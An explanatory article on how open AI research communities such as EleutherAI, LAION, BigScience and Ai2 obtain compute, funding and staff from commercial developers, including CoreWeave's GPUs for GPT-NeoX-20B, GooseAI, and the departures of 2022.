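# Relations between open research communities and commercial AI developers

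## What open research communities are and why they deal with companies

An open research community is a group that anyone may join, whose members mostly work unpaid and share their results publicly. Since 2020, several such groups have trained artificial intelligence (AI) models, assembled datasets and written research software. The best documented is EleutherAI, which started as a chat server in 2020 and became a non-profit institute in 2023. Others include LAION, a German association that publishes image datasets, and BigScience, a workshop that ran for just over a year and trained a multilingual language model. All of them have dealt closely with commercial developers, meaning companies that train AI models or sell access to them. Companies have lent the groups computers, hired their members and used their work. The groups need companies mainly because volunteers cannot pay to train a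 large model.

### What it takes to train a language model

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Its developers begin with pretraining, the most expensive stage, in which a program works through the text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned. In post-training, they might then train the model on sample questions with good answers, or use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains it towards answers that people prefer.

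Pretraining takes text, software, people who know how to run the process, and compute, meaning processor time. Volunteers can find the text and write the software. The non-profit Common Crawl publishes copies of web pages that anyone may download, and others can copy a training program for free once someone has written it. Skilled people are scarcer. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed developers of 14 open models. A developer from the SpeakLeash Foundation, which builds Polish models, told them that few people in Poland had the expertise to help with training.

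Compute is the hardest resource to get. Training Teuken-7B, a model for the official languages of the European Union, took 800,000 hours of computing on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most developers use for training. That is about a month on a thousand chips. Teuken-7B is a small model, with seven billion parameters, and the figure excludes the other experiments its developers ran. Linåker and colleagues found that open projects get compute through agreements with public supercomputing centres, research credits from cloud companies (which rent out computers over the internet), or partnerships with cloud and hardware vendors. Projects that can't get compute from a public centre therefore need a company to provide it.

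### How EleutherAI began and how it works

In mid-2020 the AI company OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI kept the parameters to itself and let approved users query the model over the internet. On a server of the chat platform Discord, a few enthusiasts started talking about building their own version. One of them, Connor Leahy, still had access to TPUs, Google's AI chips, which a Google research programme had provided for earlier work on GPT-3's predecessor. In July 2020 Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened a separate server to reproduce GPT-3 in public. They called it LibreAI and soon renamed it EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty. A year later, EleutherAI (2021) wrote that nobody had expected to get very far, but it was the height of the pandemic and they had little else to do.

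In *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), five members of the group describe its early participants as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from outside machine learning. Laurence Golding, a web developer, joined after seeing a Reddit post and spent the next month scraping and processing data. Janko Prester, a front-end engineer, found a way to contribute because machine learning engineers dislike JavaScript but still need it. Eric Hallahan, an undergraduate, intended only to watch, but within about five months he was co-writing papers and helping with the group's training code. Phang and colleagues say members wanted the public to be able to use and study a model as capable as GPT-3, so that its dangers would not stay hidden.

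A project usually starts in chat, often when someone has read a new paper. That person runs a few small experiments alone. If others are interested, they volunteer, and once the plan is clear enough the group can ask for a share of EleutherAI's pooled compute and perhaps its own channel on the server. Anyone can read that channel, so visitors may spot a problem or offer to help. At the end the members announce the result to the whole server. The paper can come much later. Members developed VQGAN-CLIP, an early program for making images from text descriptions, in spring 2021 and took about a year to write it up.

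EleutherAI has no formal membership, and anyone can read its discussions, including those about failed experiments, except in a few channels for administration and moderation. In late 2021, while training its largest model, EleutherAI left the live training log on the open web without telling anyone, to see who would notice. As far as EleutherAI could tell, the first to notice was an anonymous user of the message board 4chan.

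Phang and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks to working this way. Volunteers lose interest, deliver late, or don't deliver at all. A better-funded laboratory can take an idea from the chat and publish it first without giving credit, a risk the group accepted. Although members think carefully before releasing a major model or dataset, they cannot vet every conversation for infohazards, which are true information whose spread could cause harm.

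EleutherAI's trouble keeping volunteers became acute in 2022, when several leaders left for other employers. Stella Biderman, a mathematician who had become one of the group's organisers, concluded that it was very hard to keep people working for free once the group had taught them skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. In early 2023 EleutherAI incorporated as a non-profit research institute, explaining that most contributors could not sustain cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour job. It now has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with a dozen or so regular volunteers and outside collaborators. That stretches the definition of an open community, since so many of the regulars now draw a salary. The Discord server is still public, though EleutherAI asks people who are only learning about the field to watch rather than talk.

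EleutherAI's main releases, with the dates from its own histories and EleutherAI's blog, are:

| Date | Release | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2021 | The Pile | 800 gigabytes of text for pretraining |
| 21 March 2021 | GPT-Neo | Language models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters |
| June 2021 | GPT-J-6B | Language model with 6 billion parameters |
| 2021 | LM Evaluation Harness | Software for running standard tests on language models |
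| 9 February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | Language model with 20 billion parameters, trained with the group's GPT-NeoX software on chips from the cloud company CoreWeave |
| 16 December 2022 | Pythia | Family of models of different sizes, with saved copies from throughout training |
| June 2025 | Common Pile v0.1 | Openly licensed text for pretraining |

### Other ways to organise

Few groups work as publicly as EleutherAI. LAION, for example, has a public Discord server, but Phang and colleagues observe that much of its research happens on a private one until it is ready to publish. LAION formed in the summer of 2021, after OpenAI had presented DALL-E, an image generator. One of its organisers recalls in Helmholtz's *Artificial intelligence for all* (2023) that they immediately wanted a similar model that scientists could study freely, and found fellow enthusiasts online, including Christoph Schuhmann,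 a high school teacher in Hamburg. The team worked without pay, according to Gulf News' *The future of AI relies on a high school teacher's free database*, and in 2021 received a single donation from Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts most open models. Some members are paid by other organisations for related work. LAION's *The network* lists several researchers at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, including LAION's scientific lead, Jenia Jitsev.

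BigScience was larger and more formal. Between May 2021 and July 2022, more than 1,000 volunteers, divided into working groups on subjects such as data governance and bias, helped to make the language model BLOOM, which was trained on a French public supercomputer. Accounts differ on how open the project was. Ding, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access*, describe it as open to any interested participant, while Phang and colleagues call its chat workspace invite-only and closed to outsiders. Linåker and colleagues report that the organisers first invited 200 to 300 people, then put out an open call that drew about 1,000. The two descriptions may both be right, since it seems that anyone could ask to take part but only participants could read the chat. Far fewer people controlled the project than took part in it. Hugging Face coordinated it, and the company's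 chief scientific officer had the final say. Between 12 and 45 people worked on it full-time, and only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators.

Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, runs a research community that is older than the company. In 2017 a group of friends, classmates and engineers started for.ai, where beginners could do research with experienced people. Two of them, Aidan Gomez and Ivan Zhang, later co-founded Cohere, which revived the group in June 2022 as Cohere For AI and renamed it Cohere Labs in April 2025. Cohere Labs now has 4,500 members from 150 countries. People apply to join, and members who propose a programme that attracts enough interest can lead it with help from Cohere's staff, according to Cohere Labs' *This is where all the magic happens*. More than 3,000 people contributed to its best-known project, Aya, a model that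 covers 101 languages. Linåker and colleagues class Aya as having a non-profit sponsor in one passage and a company sponsor in another, which is understandable because Cohere Labs is the non-profit arm of a company.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle is a non-profit institute with salaried researchers rather than volunteers. One advertisement, Ai2's *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology*, offers a postdoctoral researcher $159,650 and plenty of GPU time, and the institute plans to release the code, data and models from the work. Salaries solve the problem of volunteers drifting away, but Ai2 still needs outside support. Google is giving it about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into an open climate tool (Bishop 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). Linåker and colleagues note that institutes like Ai2 rely heavily on partners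 and donors, who gain some soft influence over the work. Ai2 still publishes a great deal, and on 30 November 2026 it announced a week of releases ranging from model training to research agents.

### What developers want and who decides

The broadest evidence on motives and control comes from Linåker and colleagues, who interviewed 17 developers, mostly for 30 to 60 minutes each. Two of the researchers checked the coding of every transcript. To choose projects, the team first listed the 250 most downloaded text models on Hugging Face that met their criteria for reuse. Community-driven projects were missing from the list, so the team added EleutherAI, BigScience and others from their own knowledge of the field. By downloads, at least, volunteers' models are no longer the most used. The study is limited because it covers people who build and run projects, not ordinary contributors or users,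 and because one of the four researchers works at Hugging Face, which is itself in the sample.

The interviewees gave social, economic and technological motives, and the mix varied by employer. EleutherAI, BigScience and the German consortium OpenGPT-X all set out to build open versions of OpenAI's models. Masakhane, an African grassroots group, wanted datasets that African researchers could use without paying. BAAI, a Beijing institute, found that open releases helped it recruit people who might otherwise have gone to industry. At SCB 10X, the innovation arm of a Thai bank, a developer said that nobody talks about a model that stays inside the company. Meta promotes its Llama models on other firms' devices and platforms. Volunteers and companies can therefore want the same model released for different reasons, so agreements between them are easier to reach than one might expect.

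Linåker and colleagues distinguish grassroots projects from those led by a company, a research institute or a group of institutes. Grassroots projects are sponsored by either a non-profit or a company. Even these have a core group that makes the decisions. EleutherAI's staff keep control of GPT-NeoX, which dozens of users run in production to train models, and the LM Evaluation Harness, which has thousands of users, because a careless change would break those users' work. Volunteers organise other projects themselves, and sometimes lead official ones when the staff have no time. EleutherAI's interviewee saw BigScience as a warning against working by committee, which took a lot of time and produced compromise.

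Openness also changes over a model's life. Few outsiders can take part in pretraining because the work is expensive and hard to divide. Most collaboration comes after release, when anyone with modest means can adapt or test the model.

Safety hardly came up in the interviews, apart from copyright and data licensing. Linåker and colleagues call the absence striking, but it may partly reflect their questions, which concerned collaboration, motives and governance. EleutherAI, however, wrote in 2021 that safety research had always been a primary motivation.

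### Openness, capabilities and safety

People use "open" loosely when describing AI models. An open-weight model, such as Llama, is one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, even if its data and training code remain secret. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and evaluation tools, so outsiders can examine how its makers trained it and, if they have the compute, train it again. Fully open models are much rarer; *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives Pythia, Ai2's OLMo and the Swiss model Apertus as examples. A model can also become less open over time. EleutherAI trained Pythia on The Pile, which it no longer offers for direct download because of copyright problems.

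Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to reduce the harm they could do. Alignment research is the part of safety research that deals with the systems' goals and behaviour. These definitions classify research by its purpose, but its effects may differ. For example, EleutherAI designed Pythia to show how models change as they train, a question in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. A company could use the findings to train a better product.

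An open release can advance AI capabilities, making possible what no one could do before, or spread them, letting more people do what a few already could. Advances are measured against the frontier, the most capable models that exist at a given time, public or not. When EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, it was the largest language model that anyone could freely download. GPT-3 was almost nine times its size and more than a year older. Judged by size alone, the release spread capabilities without advancing them. But EleutherAI also published training software and a technical account of the work. If a company at the frontier learned something from those, the release could also have advanced capabilities.

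## How companies supply compute and money, and what they receive

Google was EleutherAI's first supplier of compute. Connor Leahy got TPUs through the company's TPU Research Cloud, which lends them to researchers for free. They offered far more computing power than a hobbyist could afford to rent, and the group used them to train GPT-Neo and later GPT-J-6B. Google seems to have asked for little in return. A developer at the National Library of Norway, who trained models on TPUs that Google had granted, told Linåker and colleagues that the only requirement was to keep the research open and publish it.

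Google benefited indirectly. To use TPUs, the volunteers had to write their programs in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. Models this large also required an obscure extension called Mesh TensorFlow. EleutherAI compared the documentation to a Kafkaesque nightmare. Members later switched to JAX, a newer Google library, and published training code for it. Google therefore gained public code for its chips and people who knew how to use them.

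CoreWeave, a company founded in 2017 that rents out GPUs, made a more specific offer, which Stella Biderman announced on EleutherAI's server on 2 January 2021, the day after The Pile came out. CoreWeave would provide the GPUs to train a language model on the scale of GPT-3. In exchange, EleutherAI would thank the company "very loudly", publish the model's weights for anyone to use, and distil the model, which means training a smaller model that imitates it and is cheaper to run. Neither side would pay the other.

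Biderman told members that they had already planned to distil and publish the model, so the only new obligation was to thank CoreWeave. She added that CoreWeave's staff were excited about open-source code and about "breaking Microsoft's monopoly". The company also had a commercial interest, because it rented out GPUs. Few people own enough GPUs to run a model the size of GPT-3, so anyone who downloaded one would probably have to rent some.

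### From the GPU shortage to GPT-NeoX-20B

By July 2021 EleutherAI had software that could train a model of 175 billion parameters, but it didn't have the hardware. CoreWeave was still trying to find enough GPUs during a global shortage. In the meantime, EleutherAI used its spare TPUs to train GPT-J-6B.

CoreWeave finished building a cluster for the project in the second half of 2021. The volunteers had never used InfiniBand, the fast network that connected the cluster's servers, and EleutherAI recalls that they needed two weeks of trial and error to get acceptable speed. They then started the training run without checking that they had enough storage. To keep copies of the model from throughout training, someone had to move them off the disk by hand before it filled up, and the run crashed more than once because everybody forgot.

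*GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes training a model of 20 billion parameters on twelve servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. One GPU could not hold the model and the extra data that training requires, so the team split each copy of the model across the eight GPUs in a server. The twelve copies processed different text and combined their results at every step. Keeping each copy inside one server kept the heaviest traffic between GPUs off the network.

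The team had the resources for only one full-size training run. Developers normally test different settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the model's parameters move at each step. EleutherAI instead took its settings from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, choosing a learning rate between those of the 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions. Black and colleagues concede that these settings were almost certainly not the best. They also found a mistake in their code when it was too late to restart training, although small experiments suggested that it did no harm.

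Free GPUs also didn't cover the group's cash expenses. When Black and colleagues compared their model with GPT-3, they had to pay OpenAI for each query, so they could afford to test GPT-3 only on questions without worked examples. They tested their own model both with and without examples.

EleutherAI had intended to release the model at the end of 2021. By then the model had been trained on all of The Pile once, about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and was still improving. The team began a second pass through the same text and stopped training in late January 2022.

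### What the training run was worth

A training run takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. For each token, the GPUs perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters to improve it.

GPT-NeoX-20B has 20 billion parameters, but EleutherAI has published two different figures for the tokens. Its retrospective gives 400 billion. Black and colleagues report 150,000 steps, each covering 1,538 passages of 2,048 tokens, and that comes to 472 billion. (The 1,538 is probably a misprint for 1,536, which is what the paper's settings imply, but the total rounds to 472 billion either way.) With the higher figure, the run took:

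6 × 20 billion × 472 billion ≈ 5.7 × 10²² operations

Each GPU performed 117 trillion operations a second, or about 10¹⁹ a day. At that speed, the total number of operations would take 5,600 GPU-days, or 58 days on 96 GPUs.

The training took 1,830 hours, or 76 days. Most of the gap probably comes from activation checkpointing, a technique that saves memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again when they are needed. This adds about two operations per parameter for each token. With 8 operations instead of 6, the estimate rises to 78 days. The same calculation with 400 billion tokens gives 66 days. Crashes may have added some time, but the paper's token count fits the actual training time much better than the retrospective's.

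Neither EleutherAI nor CoreWeave gave a dollar value for the GPUs when they announced the model. The table uses a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, purely for illustration.

| Basis | GPU-days | Days on 96 GPUs | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, 400 billion tokens | 4,700 | 49 | $230,000 |
| Formula, 472 billion tokens | 5,600 | 58 | $270,000 |
| Formula with recomputation, 472 billion tokens | 7,500 | 78 | $360,000 |
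| Recorded training time | 7,300 | 76 | $350,000 |
| Recorded time including tests and evaluation | 11,000 | 115 | $530,000 |

The last row includes another 920 hours the team spent on scaling experiments, testing and evaluation. On this assumption, CoreWeave's contribution was worth about half a million dollars, and each extra dollar in the hourly price would add $264,000. The cost to CoreWeave is harder to judge. It didn't have to pay the rental price for its own GPUs, but during a shortage it could presumably have rented them to someone else.

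EleutherAI originally planned a model the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. By the same arithmetic, GPT-3 took between five and six times as much compute as GPT-NeoX-20B. Training it on CoreWeave's 96 GPUs would have taken 11 months by the basic formula and about 14 with recomputation. EleutherAI had the software for a model of that size but too few chips. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) puts OpenAI's spending on GPT-3 at $4.6 million. A proportional share for GPT-NeoX-20B would be about $830,000, which suggests that half a million dollars is at least the right order of magnitude.

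### GooseAI and CoreWeave's return

EleutherAI announced GPT-NeoX-20B on 2 February 2022 and promised to release the weights on 9 February. People who wanted to try the model sooner could use GooseAI, a paid service that opened on the day of the announcement. CoreWeave owned GooseAI jointly with Anlatan, the company behind the AI writing service NovelAI. CoreWeave (2022) advertised savings of more than 70 per cent and told customers of other well-known services that they could switch by changing two lines of code. The name came from a joke in April 2021, when EleutherAI pretended to rename itself GooseAI. Its members said they had "memed" the real service into existence.

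The terms Biderman had announced a year earlier did not include GooseAI's head start. It did little harm to the open release, since the weights came out on the promised day and any of CoreWeave's competitors could then offer the model too. For that week, however, the public could use the volunteer-built model only through a company's product. EleutherAI's members spent the same week hurrying to finish the tests and write the paper. In their announcements, neither partner mentioned a distilled version of the model or any payment to EleutherAI from GooseAI's sales.

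EleutherAI publicly credited CoreWeave, naming the company when it announced GPT-NeoX-20B and thanking four of its staff in the paper. The first person thanked, Max Hjelm, was also the press contact for CoreWeave's own announcement. There, CoreWeave called GPT-NeoX-20B the largest publicly available language model and noted that EleutherAI had trained it on CoreWeave's cluster. This was useful evidence for the company, which still listed visual effects and blockchain alongside machine learning among its markets. Future customers could see that outsiders had trained a large model on its machines and read exactly how fast the machines had run.

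### Stability AI and the donors to the institute

In the summer of 2022, after several leaders had left, Biderman helped current and former contributors find money to work on EleutherAI's projects part-time. Stability AI, which released the image generator Stable Diffusion, provided what EleutherAI calls "critical support" that summer. EleutherAI's retrospective doesn't give an amount or any conditions.

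Stability AI's return is also less clear than CoreWeave's. It hired most of the community's members with image generation experience, and their research gradually left EleutherAI's server. But the work that the company helped revive at EleutherAI was largely on interpretability, including Pythia, and had no obvious product use for an image company. The support may have built goodwill among open-source researchers, whom Stability AI needed as employees and collaborators.

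The non-profit institute of 2023 had a longer list of donors. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists Stability AI, Hugging Face, the GPU rental companies CoreWeave and Lambda, the design company Canva, and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the code-hosting site GitHub. Their money allowed 20 researchers to work full-time. Phang and colleagues had already thanked CoreWeave, Stability AI, Lambda and Friedman for their help in October 2022, along with Google's TPU programme and a group called The Eye.

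Several of these companies stood to benefit if more people used open models, because they host such models or rent out the GPUs to run them. Shivanshu Purohit, EleutherAI's head of engineering, told The NonProfit Times that researchers at other laboratories now found it easier to persuade executives to release work openly, because the executives had seen the good publicity EleutherAI received. Purohit also said that non-profit status had allowed the institute to accept money from Hugging Face and Stability AI. The institute meant to stay independent of its donors, according to Whole Whale's *EleutherAI Seeks To Make Open-Source AI Research a Nonprofit Enterprise*.

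Stability AI then ran into financial trouble, and its chief executive resigned in March 2024. EleutherAI survived, but it is hard to tell how much support it lost. In February 2025 The Chronicle of Philanthropy still listed Stability AI as a backer, without giving amounts or dates. EleutherAI now has a staff of 15, down from the 20 people it could pay in 2023. Stability AI's difficulties might explain part of the drop, as might rival employers, who have tripled or quadrupled the pay of people they hired away.

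The other backers on the 2025 list were Hugging Face and two philanthropic organisations: Open Philanthropy, whose money comes largely from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and Omidyar Network, which the founder of eBay set up. The Decoder's 2023 list, by contrast, consisted of companies and one former executive. EleutherAI's annual budget was under $3 million, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million just to train one model.

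Only some of EleutherAI's funding sources in 2026 are public. Its home page lists partners in particular programmes, including Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the safety organisation FAR.AI, but no funders. Among other groups, Cohere Labs relies on its parent company, while Ai2 combines donations with a large public grant.

Foundations also have worries, and Biderman says they often ask, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?" OpenAI began as a non-profit and received about $137 million in donations in its first four years, then restructured in 2019 so that it could take money from investors. A prominent venture capitalist offered to raise $100 million for EleutherAI, more than 30 times its annual budget, if it gave up its non-profit status, but Biderman declined.

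### Public supercomputers and the grant to Ai2

Governments can also provide compute, and some of their supercomputing centres have approached AI developers themselves. BigScience began when an administrator of Jean Zay, the French public supercomputer, invited Hugging Face to stress-test the machine, one of the company's developers told Linåker and colleagues. The project grew, and its organisers persuaded the government to pay for more GPUs to train BLOOM. In Poland, the Cyfronet centre approached the SpeakLeash Foundation while building the Helios supercomputer. The centre needed to run benchmarks anyway and preferred a test that would also produce a language model.

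Like CoreWeave, these centres wanted something in return, and a long training run exposes a new machine's faults by using every part of it at once. A public centre doesn't need a product to sell, so BigScience had no equivalent of GooseAI. Public compute has limits, though. A developer from Masakhane, the African language group, described Canada's shared academic system as good enough, but not for models on the scale of Meta's Llama.

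EleutherAI has also used public machines. Together with LAION and the Canadian institute Mila, it won time on Summit, a US government supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and its staff taught the laboratory how to train language models. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, Biderman told a US Senate forum that this was the only major grant on the machine for research to advance AI, and argued that the United States should do much more of this. She said that no American university had trained a language model with 20 billion parameters or more, while five academic institutions in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had.

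The largest American response so far is a 2025 grant of $152 million to Ai2 to build open AI infrastructure for science, with $77 million from Nvidia and the rest from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) announced in May that the resulting cluster of Nvidia B300 systems is now running and that Cirrascale, a commercial cloud company, manages it. The grant has already supported several projects, including Molmo 2, a model that understands video, and Olmo Hybrid, a language model that in some cases needs only about half as much training data as its predecessors.

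Ai2 plans to release models, data and methods from the work, including the intermediate results that companies usually keep private. Ai2 estimates that the exploratory work that produces these results takes up 82 per cent of the compute used to develop a model in some cases. For GPT-NeoX-20B, the share was about a third, based on recorded hours, probably because EleutherAI had borrowed its settings from OpenAI. If Ai2 publishes its experiments, other groups could save compute in the same way.

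Nvidia presumably expects to benefit because Ai2's researchers will develop and publish their methods on its newest systems, and people who want to reproduce the work will find it easiest to use the same kind. Google gained roughly the same benefit from lending TPUs, on a much smaller scale.

### Whether suppliers steer the research

A group that can't work without donated GPUs has a reason to keep the donor happy. A company could use this dependence to decide what the group studies or publishes.

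The known conditions are mild. CoreWeave asked EleutherAI to do what it already planned to do and to thank the company. Linåker and colleagues found that cloud companies often give research credits on one condition, that the recipients publish openly. Chip makers and cloud companies also send engineers to help set up the training, as Google, Amazon and Nvidia did for AI Singapore, a national programme that builds models for Southeast Asian languages. None of these arrangements gives the supplier a say over the results.

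EleutherAI's change of direction is also evidence against tight control by its funders. While CoreWeave and Lambda were funding it, EleutherAI moved away from training the largest open models and towards interpretability and evaluation, even though both companies rent out GPUs and would be expected to favour larger training runs. By the end of 2022 other developers had released larger open models, and EleutherAI's members felt free to do the research they had wanted such models for.

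Suppliers strongly influenced the size and timing of models and the tools used to train them. EleutherAI wanted a model as large as GPT-3 but got a much smaller one, a year after the deal, because that was all the available GPUs allowed. It wrote its first training software for Google's chips, then wrote new software when CoreWeave offered GPUs. CoreWeave's joint venture could sell the model before anyone else had the weights.

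A company can also influence research by choosing whom to help. CoreWeave did not need to change EleutherAI's plans because it had picked a group whose plans suited it. A group that wanted to study something less useful to a cloud company might never have received an offer. This kind of influence is more plausible than direct orders and much harder to detect, because projects that nobody funds rarely leave a record.

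Most of the evidence also comes from the suppliers and the people they helped, who have reasons to speak well of each other. EleutherAI had promised to praise CoreWeave, so its gratitude is weak evidence that the deal had no drawbacks.

The communities mainly reply that depending on companies for access to finished models would be worse. Biderman told the Senate forum that companies regularly suspend the accounts of researchers who test the limits of closed models. A company that donated GPUs can stop donating, but it can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Black and colleagues went further, writing that giving people access to large models also means giving them access to computers. They invited researchers to get in touch if they lacked the hardware to study GPT-NeoX-20B.

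Biderman also argues that the field needs experts who have no financial stake in whether the technology sells, which is why EleutherAI turned down the $100 million and why she wants governments to pay for compute. Public money reduces dependence on companies but doesn't end it. EleutherAI gained access to Lumi, a European public supercomputer, through a partnership with chip vendors, and Nvidia is paying for half of Ai2's project.

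## How staff move between communities and companies

Companies also hire people from the communities they support. Volunteers who help train a large model learn rare skills, and they work in public, where any employer can see what they do. An employer can offer them a salary and far more computing power than a volunteer group could borrow. EleutherAI lost several of its leaders in 2022 and nearly stopped functioning. In 2026 Ai2 lost at least ten people to Microsoft, although its researchers already had salaries.

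### What volunteers learn and who is watching

EleutherAI's volunteers learned a lot from their own mistakes. The test scores they reported when they announced GPT-NeoX-20B were too low because of a bug in the code that merged the pieces of the model. On some standard tests, those scores were worse than those of a rival with 13 billion parameters.

The volunteers also discovered that test scores could depend heavily on how answers were scored. MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, has multiple-choice questions with answers labelled "a" to "d", and testers normally check which letter the model considers most likely. According to EleutherAI, when the volunteers compared the likelihood of the full answers instead, scores rose about as much as they would have if the model had been 26 times larger. Such things are hard to learn without a large model to work on, and companies that train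 models need people who know them.

Beginners could learn too. One member, known as Orz, joined while looking for an open alternative to GitHub's coding assistant. Orz knew only older text-processing techniques but ended up taking part in state-of-the-art research. The CARP project's team wrote that EleutherAI had taught them to coordinate work on a scale that most independent researchers and doctoral students never see. EleutherAI collected these comments for its own retrospective, so they are probably more favorable than average. But employers also seem to have rated the training highly, since they hired so many of the people who received it.

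EleutherAI considers working in public a crucial part of its marketing. Public work also makes it easy for companies to recruit researchers, as the community's work on image generation shows. On 19 July 2021, OpenAI released a set of image generators, having judged that they could produce only the categories of object in their training data. Within six days, a member with the username RiversHaveWings had found a way to steer them with text descriptions. The program ran in Google Colab, which lets people run code in a web browser, so anyone could try it. Companies could identify people with this skill from their public work, without needing CVs.

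### The departures of 2022

After releasing GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, EleutherAI went quiet for so long that members sometimes wondered whether the group was finished. EleutherAI attributes this mainly to former leaders leaving for new employers and to the remaining active members working mostly on projects organised by other groups. Both problems were self-reinforcing. People wanted to be where the activity was, so they went to work elsewhere, which left less research on the server and less reason for others to stay.

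A volunteer community is especially vulnerable to this cycle. A company that loses an engineer can still attract applicants with a salary, even if many of its staff have left. EleutherAI had no salary to offer. People came to its server to talk to researchers who were doing their work there, so each researcher who left made the server less attractive to newcomers.

The table lists the moves that EleutherAI has described. It places most of them between April and July 2022 but gives few exact dates.

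| Who | When | Destination | Role there | Later ties to EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy and Sid Black | March 2022 | Conjecture, an alignment research company | Founders | Leahy joined the board of EleutherAI's institute |
| Louis Castricato | Spring 2022 | CarperAI | Founder | – |
| Ben Wang | 2022 | OpenAI | Language model research | – |
| Leo Gao | 2022 | OpenAI | Alignment research | Gao still took part in alignment discussions |
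| Most of the text-to-image researchers, including Katherine Crowson | 2022 | Stability AI | Image generation research | Crowson organised a project on the server |
| Tanishq Abraham | By early 2023 | MedARC, which applies AI to biomedicine | Founder | – |

Only OpenAI and Stability AI were existing companies, and the other destinations were new organisations founded by EleutherAI members. Some of the people who stayed also worked on other projects. Stella Biderman, for example, became heavily involved in BigScience, which took time away from EleutherAI. But through BigScience she met Hailey Schoelkopf, who went on to do much of the work on Pythia, and Colin Raffel, who later joined the institute's board.

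Members remained as productive as before. In the condensed version of its retrospective, EleutherAI counts 28 papers and 10 codebases that they produced in 18 months. During the lull, however, EleutherAI itself led very little of their research, with the belated VQGAN-CLIP paper as the main exception. The departures therefore harmed EleutherAI as a place to work more than they reduced the total amount of open research.

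Alignment research suffered more than most subjects. So many of EleutherAI's alignment researchers were at Conjecture and OpenAI that it could do little beyond interpretability, and one departure could stop even an interpretability project. Early in 2022 Igor Ostrovsky, Biderman and a member called Nostalgebraist developed the Tuned Lens, a tool for reading a model's predictions from its intermediate layers. Then Ostrovsky started a company, the others were busy, and the work stalled until Nora Belrose picked it up. Belrose, who had come to EleutherAI after a friend mentioned the research in one of its public channels, expanded the tool into several new projects.

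### People who kept one foot in each place

Some volunteers stayed involved after companies hired them. Gao went to OpenAI to continue the same alignment agenda and still joined discussions on EleutherAI's server. Stability AI supported its new researchers in releasing their work openly, and Crowson kept collaborating with EleutherAI's members. How much a community loses when a member takes a job depends partly on what the employer lets that person publish.

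Wes Brown moved the other way, from a company to a volunteer project. Brown had a background in high-performance computing and networking, and found EleutherAI while looking for alternatives to existing AI storytelling services. After getting GPT-Neo to run on a small Nvidia computer, Brown became involved with Anlatan and worked on the software that ran EleutherAI's models in NovelAI, Anlatan's writing service. Later, when EleutherAI was preparing to train GPT-NeoX-20B, Brown helped with the InfiniBand network in CoreWeave's cluster.

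Brown then helped design and build the system behind GooseAI, a paid service from Anlatan and CoreWeave. EleutherAI, whose free model had drawn Brown into the field, gained an experienced network engineer, and the companies got someone who knew the new model's hardware well. Brown describes this as a career change into machine learning infrastructure.

### CarperAI

CarperAI grew out of EleutherAI's work on preference learning, which trains a model on people's judgements of which answers are better. Louis Castricato finished a research project on it in late 2021 and was starting to find a single Discord channel too confining. OpenAI had recently developed InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions much better than the original. Castricato noticed that nobody was building an open equivalent, and founded CarperAI in the spring of 2022 to build one.

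InstructGPT's developers used RLHF. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, describes three steps that became the standard recipe:

1. People write good answers to sample questions, and the developers train the model to imitate them.
2. People compare different answers from the model. The developers use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer.
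3. The first model answers more questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model so that it earns higher scores.

Each step requires different data and software, and the third requires running several models together. A university group or small company that wanted to try RLHF in 2022 would have had to write much of the software itself. CarperAI wanted every laboratory, academic or commercial, to be able to use the method. It released two major software libraries: trlX, which is for RLHF, and OpenELM.

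CarperAI grew to 13 full-time staff and more than 40 volunteers in about eight months. EleutherAI was struggling to keep people for part of that time, but CarperAI's growth shows that volunteers were still available. CarperAI had a specific goal that no other open group was pursuing, and it paid people to keep the work moving. EleutherAI soon adopted a similar mix of staff and volunteers. CarperAI's growth was still a loss for EleutherAI's server because it gave people interested in RLHF another place to go.

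### Paid posts and an institute

Before leaving, Leahy had concluded that volunteers will not do boring work unless someone pays them. Biderman came to agree that EleutherAI was too chaotic to keep its people. She had offers from companies that build language models, but felt it would be wrong to give up open-source AI. Instead, she spent the summer of 2022 planning how to reorganise EleutherAI.

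Biderman thought the most urgent problem was that people had stopped working on the server. She reasoned that some visitors would join in if they could again watch researchers work. She opened a public channel for Pythia and persuaded Crowson and Aran Komatsuzaki to organise projects there too. Stability AI, which had hired away the image researchers, supported the effort, and some contributors now had part-time funding.

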